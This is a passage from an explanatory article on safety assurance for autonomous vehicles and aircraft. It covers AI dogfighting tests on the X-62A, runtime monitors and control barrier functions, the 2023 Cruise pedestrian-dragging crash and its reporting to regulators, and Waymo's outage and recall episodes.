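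Nobody can fully verify the neural networks in that software, so the Air Force Test Pilot School had to make the flights safe by other means. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said there was no civil or military route to certifying machine learning for flight-critical systems, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

### Learned controllers in a dogfight

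The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) to find out whether pilots could trust AI in close-range dogfights. Developers trained the AI controllers by reinforcement learning in billions of simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so a controller could have won with manoeuvres that would break a real jet. The team added structural limits before the live dogfights.

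AI controllers first flew the X-62A on 12 test flights against simulated opponents between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Some of these flights were for a second Air Force programme.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot, the first such dogfight. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 mph (536 m/s). If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, as saying that the best pilots need a few tenths of a second to act. The jet also needs time to roll and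 turn, so a safety pilot who noticed a mistake at that distance could have done little about it.

Two pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI. Kohler said they never had to during the dogfights, and ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the same of the earlier flights. A speaker in a DARPA video said there were "no violations of the training rules", which cover safety and ethical conduct. Officials declined to say who won the dogfights.

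These results are encouraging, but they don't establish how reliable any one controller was. By the 3/n rule, 21 ACE flights without a takeover are compatible with pilots needing to take over on up to one flight in seven. Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over those flights. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that they sometimes loaded changes while the jet waited to take off, and switched between versions in the air. Valpiani also said that the AI sometimes behaved differently from what the team expected.

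The tests were acceptable mainly because of protections the aircraft already had. Its "safety trips" automatically disconnect the experimental software, for example when the jet is about to leave its safe range of speeds and forces. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team left the trips unchanged while letting "completely unproven robots" fly the jet. He said every test was low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. The official accounts don't include the number of times the trips disconnected the AI, which would be a better guide to its reliability than the number of pilot takeovers.

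In April 2026 the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to steer towards a T-38 jet, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had used simulated target data. With live data, sensor errors could affect the AI-flown jet's path. That month the school also tested enhanced safety rules to keep autonomous software within limits set by its users, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

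### A monitor, a backup and a switching rule

The best-known design for a runtime monitor is Simplex, which has three parts:

- An untrusted controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
- A simple backup controller performs less well but can keep the machine safe.
- A monitor watches the machine and decides which controller is in charge.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Engineers originally developed Simplex to test new controllers and update software on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It therefore suits a jet whose software changes between flights.

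The switching rule is the hardest part to design. If the monitor switches to the backup only after the machine breaks a limit, it may be too late to recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. A jet 300 metres above flat ground is in a recoverable state if it is flying level, but probably not if it is diving steeply. The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable, and early enough that the state can't become unrecoverable before the next check.

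Engineers can then verify the monitor, the backup and the switch without verifying the neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also removes the need to prove the backup safe in advance. During operation, the program checks whether the backup would still have a safe path after the next command. If not, the program rejects the command and follows the last path that passed the check. In the paper's case study, this prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

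### The system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive

Long before AI flew the F-16, the jet had a monitor of this kind that could overrule its human pilot. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The Air Force began using it in late 2014. It has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

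One of those pilots was a student who passed out during training. The recovery began at 8,760 feet (2,670 metres) and 652 knots (335 m/s), according to the military aviation website Fighter Sweep. If the jet was diving at 60 degrees, and about 4 g of the pull went into changing its direction, it would have needed roughly 1,400 metres of height to level out, so the manoeuvre has to begin well above the ground.

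Auto GCAS reduces false alarms by waiting until the last moment to act. A pilot who has seen the ground will normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely needs to interrupt intentional low flying. Pilots can also override it. Lockheed Martin's account gives no rate of unnecessary pull-ups, so the public evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on saves. The Fighter Sweep writer had yet to meet an F-16 pilot who disliked the system, but informal interviews can't show how often it pulls up unnecessarily.

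### Keeping the safety margin above zero

A control barrier function turns the monitor's rule into a number, h(x). Here x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and h is its safety margin. The machine has to keep:

h(x) ≥ 0

Suppose a drone flies at 12 m/s towards a fence, with 5 m/s² of braking and 0.2 s of latency. The distance to the fence is a poor safety margin, because a drone one metre away at that speed can't avoid crossing. A better margin subtracts the stopping distance:

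h = d − vt − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the fence, v the speed, t the latency and a the braking deceleration. The stopping distance is 12 × 0.2 + 12² ÷ (2 × 5) = 2.4 + 14.4 = 16.8 metres. When the drone is 30 metres from the fence, h is 13.2 metres. At 16.8 metres, h is zero, and the monitor must order full braking immediately.

A basic Simplex monitor could let the drone fly normally until that point and then brake hard. A control barrier function makes the change more gradual by limiting how fast h may shrink:

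dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and the designer chooses α, a positive number. If α is 2 per second, h may shrink at up to 12 metres per second when it is 6 metres, 6 metres per second when it is 3 metres, and not at all when it is zero. At the fastest rate allowed, h would fall from 6 metres to 2.2 metres after half a second and 0.8 metres after a full second, but it would never reach zero.

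While the drone holds a speed of 12 m/s, h shrinks by 12 metres every second. Braking slows this because a slower drone needs less room to stop. At this speed, each 1 m/s² of braking reduces the stopping distance by t + v/a = 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6 metres per second. If α is 2 and the drone is still flying at 12 m/s, the rule requires:

| Distance to fence | h | Fastest allowed shrinkage | Minimum braking |
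|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0 m | 13.2 m | 26.4 m/s | None |
| 22.8 m | 6.0 m | 12.0 m/s | None, but the limit is reached |
| 19.8 m | 3.0 m | 6.0 m/s | 2.3 m/s² |
| 16.8 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 4.6 m/s² |

The calculation treats braking as immediate and keeps 2.4 metres in reserve for the latency. Full braking at 16.8 metres remains the last resort.

A smaller α makes the monitor intervene earlier and more gently. It would begin to slow the drone 40.8 metres from the fence with α at 0.5, but only 19.8 metres away with α at 4. The earlier slowing might annoy an operator who has work to do near the fence. The monitor must also allow for the distance the drone travels between checks. If it checked every 0.1 seconds, the drone could travel 1.2 metres in that time, so the latest safe distance would rise from 16.8 to 18 metres.

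### A pilot told to break the limits

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes September 2024 tests of Guardrails, a monitor based on this theory, on the X-62A. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to exceed its limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights.

Guardrails uses a backup manoeuvre to calculate h. For the jet, this is a level turn that reverses its direction. During the flight, the program predicts the path the jet would follow if the backup took over now, and h is the smallest safety margin along that path. In the drone example, the backup is full braking, so if that would stop the drone 3 metres short of the fence, h is 3 metres.

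Instead of switching abruptly, Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is close to 0 when the jet is far from a limit and reaches 1 when h is zero. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, the backup commands a roll away from it at 20, and λ is 0.75. The combined command is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 20 = −5, so the jet rolls away at 5 degrees per second.

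In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between those heights, and the pilot always kept some control. In other tests, the pilot repeatedly turned towards a geofence, and Guardrails made the jet fly alongside it.

The tests also exposed weaknesses. The measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary there. A stronger backup response would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

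Limits can also conflict. In a steady level turn, the g-force is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. In one test the jet banked to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. At 80 degrees, a level turn would require 5.8 g, so the jet would have to exceed the g limit or lose height.

The results are good evidence that the method works on a real fighter, although Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops such safety software. Having a pilot try to break the limits is a demanding test, but a neural network could send rapidly changing commands that a pilot wouldn't. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor with a neural network flying, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The monitor prevented violations after its designers tuned it.

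### How a monitor can fail

A monitor can't enforce a limit correctly if it has the wrong position for the drone. Suppose the drone is 3 metres closer to the fence than its navigation system estimates. The monitor orders full braking at a true distance of 13.8 metres, and the drone crosses the fence at about 5.5 m/s before stopping 3 metres beyond it. If designers know that the error can reach 3 metres, they can subtract 3 from h, which makes the drone brake at an estimated distance of 19.8 metres. This doesn't help with an error much larger than they expected, like the misplaced fence in Orlando or the false altitude readings on Amazon's drones.

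The monitor and backup can also fail with the controller if all three run on the same computer. Taiwan's air force said a computer failure could have caused the loss of an F-16V and its pilot in January 2026, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). The air force is now fitting Auto GCAS to the fleet. The system should help a disoriented pilot, but it might not help if the failure also disabled the computer that runs it.

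A monitor also enforces only the limits someone has written down. During some Guardrails tests, the jet lost speed rapidly because the program had no limit on how steeply it could pitch up or on the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. Learned controllers can exploit similar gaps. Safety pilots found that the AI approached its opponent too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*. The company added a limit on closing speed to the training and reports that safety and precision improved. The pilots were useful even on flights when they never took over, because they noticed a danger the rules had missed.

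A backup can be unsafe in the situation where the monitor uses it. A level turn is reasonable at 20,000 feet with no one else nearby. In a steady turn, the radius is:

R = V²/(g × tan φ)

Here V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 km, so reversing direction moves the jet 4.7 km to one side. That could put it into a mountain or another aircraft's path. Pulling up to avoid the ground could also make the jet hit an aircraft overhead. Lockheed Martin and the US government have therefore combined ground and air collision avoidance in one system. But each added hazard makes the backup harder to design and verify, and in some situations no safe manoeuvre may exist.

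Frequent false alarms can lead many pilots to switch the monitor off, especially if it interrupts difficult manoeuvres. Suppose it intervenes unnecessarily once every 10 flight hours, while a real emergency occurs once every 10,000. Pilots would experience about 1,000 unnecessary interventions for each useful one. Waiting longer before intervening would reduce these interruptions but leave less room for errors in position, speed or braking. Designers need to count both false alarms and missed emergencies, because a monitor can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

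### Monitors for learned robot controllers

A jet's monitor can use surveyed boundaries and terrain maps, but a robot in a cluttered kitchen has to build its safety margin from sensor data. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, did this for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Their program calculates a safety function from the perceived surroundings and adjusts the robot's commands to keep the function's value positive. It protects the whole arm and treats anything in the gripper as part of the arm, since a held pan can also hit things.

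On SafeLIBERO, a set of tests with obstacles, the filter raised the collision-avoidance rate from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter, possibly because collisions often spoil a task. The filter required no retraining, so a robot maker could add it to an existing model. But the robot still collided in about one test in eleven, far too often for fast work near people. Wilkinson and colleagues also demonstrated the filter on a real robot arm with moving obstacles and human interference.

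Safety limits can address harms other than collisions. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), an earlier study by Brunke and colleagues used control barrier functions to enforce limits based on what objects are. Such a limit might keep a full cup away from a laptop even when there is no risk of the two touching. It can fail if the system misidentifies either object, an error that wouldn't affect a simple distance limit.

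*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that correlated faults are common in learned components, so a second neural network may not catch the first one's errors. Two networks trained on similar images might both miss a glass door, for example. A laser scanner could miss it too, because its beam may pass through the glass, but an ultrasonic sensor would probably detect it.

### Combat aircraft with nobody aboard

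The X-62A's safety pilots could notice problems that its monitors didn't cover. The Air Force is also keeping pilots aboard some of its next test aircraft. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, July 2026) reports the first flights of F-16s with a kit that lets AI fly them under human supervision.

The US Air Force's new uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, have no cockpit from which a pilot could take over. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's rival YFQ-44A has also flown. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

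According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, the Air Force took part in the review, and flights had resumed by 21 May. The company does not attribute the crash to a learned controller in its account.

A monitor that used the same wrong weight could have had the same error. If software assumes nine tenths of the true weight, a given force produces only nine tenths of the predicted acceleration, so a recovery manoeuvre predicted to be safe may fail. An error in the centre of gravity is also dangerous because the centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls.

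A separate check during the takeoff run could catch a large weight error. While there was still room to stop safely on the runway, the computer would compare the jet's measured acceleration with what its thrust should produce at the assumed weight, and brake if the two didn't match. This wouldn't reliably reveal a wrong centre of gravity, so the ground crew would have to check the loading before the flight.

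## Driverless cars and trucks for which stopping was not safe

A driverless car, unlike a fighter jet, can stop and wait for help. Its developers therefore design it to reach a minimal risk condition, a stopped or parked state, when it cannot continue its trip. A robotaxi with a failed sensor might pull over, shift into park and turn on its hazard lights.

The term "minimal risk condition" is a little misleading, because the remaining risk may still be high. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that J3016, the document in which the engineering society SAE defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

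Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability the car had left. With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With a more serious one, it pulled over, and if it lost its main driving functions, it stopped quickly in its lane. This ranking is sensible for a car with a broken part on an ordinary street, but it doesn't take into account whether anyone is near or under the car.

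### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

At about 9.29 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in downtown San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane when oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

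Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Together with Koopman's analysis, they give this sequence, in which zero is the moment the robotaxi hit the woman:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan meet, but it does not consider a collision between them |
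| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (9.7 m/s) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering at 19.1 mph (8.5 m/s) |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again and drags her |
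| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 ft (6 metres) further on |

Exponent calculated that she landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely only by commanding the brakes to engage by then. It did so about half a second too late. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because even drivers who expect a hazard typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond.

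Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because the software would then have had about two seconds to trigger the brakes. Koopman argues that a pedestrian stranded in the next lane was already a reason for caution. But the robotaxi had sped up while she was crossing its lane, because its model predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

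### The missing check

The dragging was avoidable, whatever the software could have done about the first impact. After a collision, the software chose its response based partly on the type of object and which side of the car it had hit. Just before impact, the lidar sensors tracking nearby objects could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

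A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact called for pulling over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the stored map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

The software did not check where the person was before it moved the car. When choosing its response, it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it could have applied a simple rule without identifying the woman. Under that rule, a car that hits something that may be a person stays still until that person's location is clear or a human has looked. Better collision detection would not replace this rule, because even a correctly recorded side impact can leave someone against a wheel.

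The car waited only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected about three seconds after it first stopped, and one reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Her feet and lower legs were visible on the left side camera throughout. If the car had stayed still for ten seconds, the staff would probably have had time to keep it stopped.

The car eventually stopped because her body resisted its movement and the wheels turned at different rates, which the software registered as a fault in the car rather than a person underneath it. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 ft (30 metres).

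A car that waits after every collision blocks traffic. Cruise had already faced criticism for cars that stalled and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Even so, checking under the car seems worth a brief traffic jam.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise first classified the accident as a minor collision, although its remote contractors in Arizona had seen and heard it. Koopman found no sign that anyone at the company called the emergency services, though a bystander did.

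At 3.45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted internally that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed government officials that day. Staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but poor internet connections probably obscured it in three of the meetings. Nobody in those meetings described the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a shorter clip that left out the dragging, and the first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also omitted it.

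These omissions made it harder for regulators to judge the danger from the other cars, though they could not make the woman's injuries worse. Cruise kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the accident an extremely rare event, but a rare accident can still expose a fault that every car in the fleet shares. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

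After the pedestrian incident, Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that the company intended to mislead them. The firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The criticism of Cruise is more convincing than the finding about intent, because a firm working for the company had little reason to exaggerate its failings.

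### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. IoT Insider quotes Waymo as saying it had introduced these checks out of caution.

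Each request may have been reasonable for a single car, but because the power cut caused them all, together they turned a precaution into a common-mode failure. The stopped cars also blocked one another. Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving some cars before others, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

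Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and raised the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could get stuck during an earthquake, flood or fire. Adding remote staff would not help a car that had lost its connection, so the car would need an onboard rule for how long to wait before cautiously crossing the junction or pulling over to the kerb.

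### What remote assistants can do

Waymo's "fleet response" staff answer questions from the car's software when it meets an unusual situation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The amount of control that remote staff have varies by company. Cruise's remote assistants could see and hear what was happening around a car. At the 2023 accident, emergency crews asked them to keep the car still while the crews freed the woman.

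Delay is a good reason to have remote staff advise a car instead of steering it. According to Exponent's report, most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead. If the video and the returning command added half a second, a car moving at 13 m/s (about 30 mph) could travel 26 metres before braking began. An onboard computer that responded in 0.2 seconds would reduce that to 2.6 metres. A remote driver could also lose the connection halfway through a turn.

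Remote advice is less sensitive to delay than remote driving. If a stationary car sends a remote adviser a query about whether a junction is working as a four-way stop, the answer will usually still be correct a few seconds later, and the onboard computer can brake for a cyclist in the meantime. But an adviser cannot prevent a collision that is one second away, or a bad decision if the software never sends a request for help, as happened with Cruise.

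Requests for advice surge when the same problem affects many cars at once, as they did for the drone supervisor in a rain shower. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars in service and ten assistants who can together answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one request every five hours, or 200 an hour for the fleet, so the staff can easily keep up.

Suppose that during a power cut each moving car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and requests confirmation from staff at one in ten. Each car then sends three requests an hour, or 3,000 for the fleet of 1,000. The staff can answer only 1,200 an hour, so the queue grows until about 600 cars are stopped. The 400 still moving then send 1,200 requests an hour, so the queue stops growing, and each stopped car waits about half an hour.

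Doubling the staff to 20 would leave about 200 cars waiting for five minutes each. If the cars requested help at only one in thirty dark traffic signals, the original ten assistants could keep up.

During the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company later announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce the number of requests they send and prevent another backlog, but the software will then have to judge more junctions alone, including ones where human drivers are ignoring the four-way rule.

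### A loaded truck on the motorway

A stopped robotaxi in a city mostly creates an obstruction at low speed. The danger is greater for a driverless freight truck. A fully loaded American truck weighs about 36 tonnes, and at 29 m/s (65 mph) its kinetic energy is:

E = ½ × 36,000 × 29² ≈ 15,000,000 joules, or 15 MJ

That is 24 times the energy of a 1.5-tonne car at the same speed. With 0.5 seconds of latency and 4 m/s² of braking, the truck's stopping distance is:

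d = 29 × 0.5 + 29² ÷ (2 × 4) = 14.5 + 105 ≈ 120 metres

The 36-tonne truck takes nearly eight seconds to stop and then blocks a lane of fast traffic. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually safer but takes longer. If the truck slows at a gentle 1.5 m/s² while it steers across, it needs about 280 metres and 19 seconds. It therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps enough steering, braking and sensing after a fault to finish the manoeuvre.

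The company Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. The next month it put a person back in the front seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025). Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that by October 2026 Aurora was again hauling freight with nobody behind the wheel and expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

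### Triangles or beacons

Even a truck parked on the shoulder is dangerous if another driver notices it too late. Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. One device goes about 10 ft behind the truck and another about 100 ft (30 metres) behind. If a curve or hilltop within 500 ft hides the truck, the driver has to place a device 100 to 500 ft away in that direction.

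Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucks, refused in December 2024, saying the request lacked adequate monitoring. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after receiving temporary permission. On 7 October 2026 the agency granted driverless trucks a five-year exemption, as Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports.

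The beacons must come on within five minutes, alongside the normal hazard lights. Operators must report within five days any crash that happens while a truck is required to use the beacons, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026). Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026) adds that the beacons need a redundant power source.

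The beacons can start flashing immediately, and nobody has to walk along a motorway to place them. Infobae reports that FMCSA reviewed studies in which drivers began to brake or change lanes further from a truck with beacons than from one with triangles. At night, they also passed the truck with beacons more slowly.

The case against using beacons instead of warning triangles is most convincing on curves and hills. A following truck at 29 m/s, with the same brakes and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, needs about 149 metres to stop. A triangle 500 ft (152 metres) behind the stopped truck would give the driver just enough distance. If the stopped truck and its beacon came into view only 60 metres ahead, the driver would have about two seconds before reaching it at that speed.

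The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, made this objection in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). The association publishes Land Line, and its members' jobs are at stake, but that doesn't change how far drivers can see around a bend or over a hilltop. A truck that can still drive after a fault could avoid stopping just beyond one, while the safety of a truck that can't would depend on other drivers seeing it in time.

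The association also asked what happens if the lights fail or the truck is on its side. A triangle needs no electricity, but a fault in the truck's power supply could both stop the truck and disable its beacons. The redundant supply addresses this if the same fault can't affect it. FMCSA replied that people also knock triangles over, misplace them or fail to put them out after a crash, and that it had no data showing beacons failed more often.

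Aurora's road experience adds little to the studies. Its 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles between October 2025 and January 2026 without a reported beacon fault, but the beacons were lit for less than ten hours in total, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026). FMCSA confirmed that no truck crashed while its beacons were on. By the 3/n rule, the crash rate could still be as high as one every 3.3 hours after ten hours without a crash. The crash reports that the exemption requires should eventually provide better evidence.

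### Recalls by software update

A car that stops on a flooded road is not in a safe state. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in San Antonio, and a creek swept it away. WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that other Waymo cars stalled in a flooded street in Austin. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can send new software to all of them, so its recalls often involve a regulatory filing and an update instead of the garage visit that a recalled car usually needs.

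Waymo's software could slow down for standing water on faster roads without stopping before reaching it. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, and all of them had received an interim update by the day of the San Antonio accident, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

Keeping driverless cars out of closed freeway lanes has been harder. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after 13 incidents in which its cars entered closed construction zones, Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports. The cars later returned to freeways, and eight more entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

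California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall, for 4,488 cars. None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury. Keeping the cars off freeways is a crude way to contain the failure, but it works even before anyone has found a reliable software fix.

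A separate recall in November concerned traffic directed by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer at a junction. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car drove forward into another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November. The Cruise software had similarly lost track of a woman who was still there. In both cases, the software should have kept treating the last known hazard as present until it had evidence that the hazard was gone.

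An update may also fail to fix the fault it was written for. NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's late-2025 update stopped its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The NTSB and NHTSA are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and its car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact. Slowing that much removes about 88 per cent of the car's kinetic energy. Waymo argues that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. But this comparison puts the human in the same situation, and a careful driver might have approached the double-parked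 vehicle more slowly.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo claims its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives another Waymo figure, 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. If these comparisons are fair, replacing human drivers on similar trips would prevent many injuries.

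The independent evidence is more limited. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year. The rate can fall while accidents rise if mileage grows faster. For example, if the cars drove four times as far and had three times as many accidents, the rate would fall by a quarter. A falling rate shows improvement, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

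A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers has to match the roads, times of day and types of crash. Human drivers don't report every minor collision, so counting only reported crashes can make them look safer than they are. Including human crashes on roads Waymo doesn't use could make Waymo look better. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, the month of the CBS report, so its figures then mostly reflected slower streets, and a car has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 25 mph.

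Serious injuries are also rare enough to leave a wide margin of error. If robotaxis had two serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 23, that would be a 91 per cent reduction, but two crashes are statistically compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 69 to 99 per cent. Deaths are even rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show, by the 3/n rule, that its rate was lower.

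Robert Sumwalt, a CBS News analyst and former NTSB chair, said driverless cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers. One reason for a higher standard is that thousands of cars in a fleet can make the same mistake, while human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent. Crash rates also leave out some important failures. The 11 cars that entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 hit nobody, so they did not add to Waymo's injury rate, even though road crews could have been working in those lanes.

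## Humanoid robots that fall when switched off

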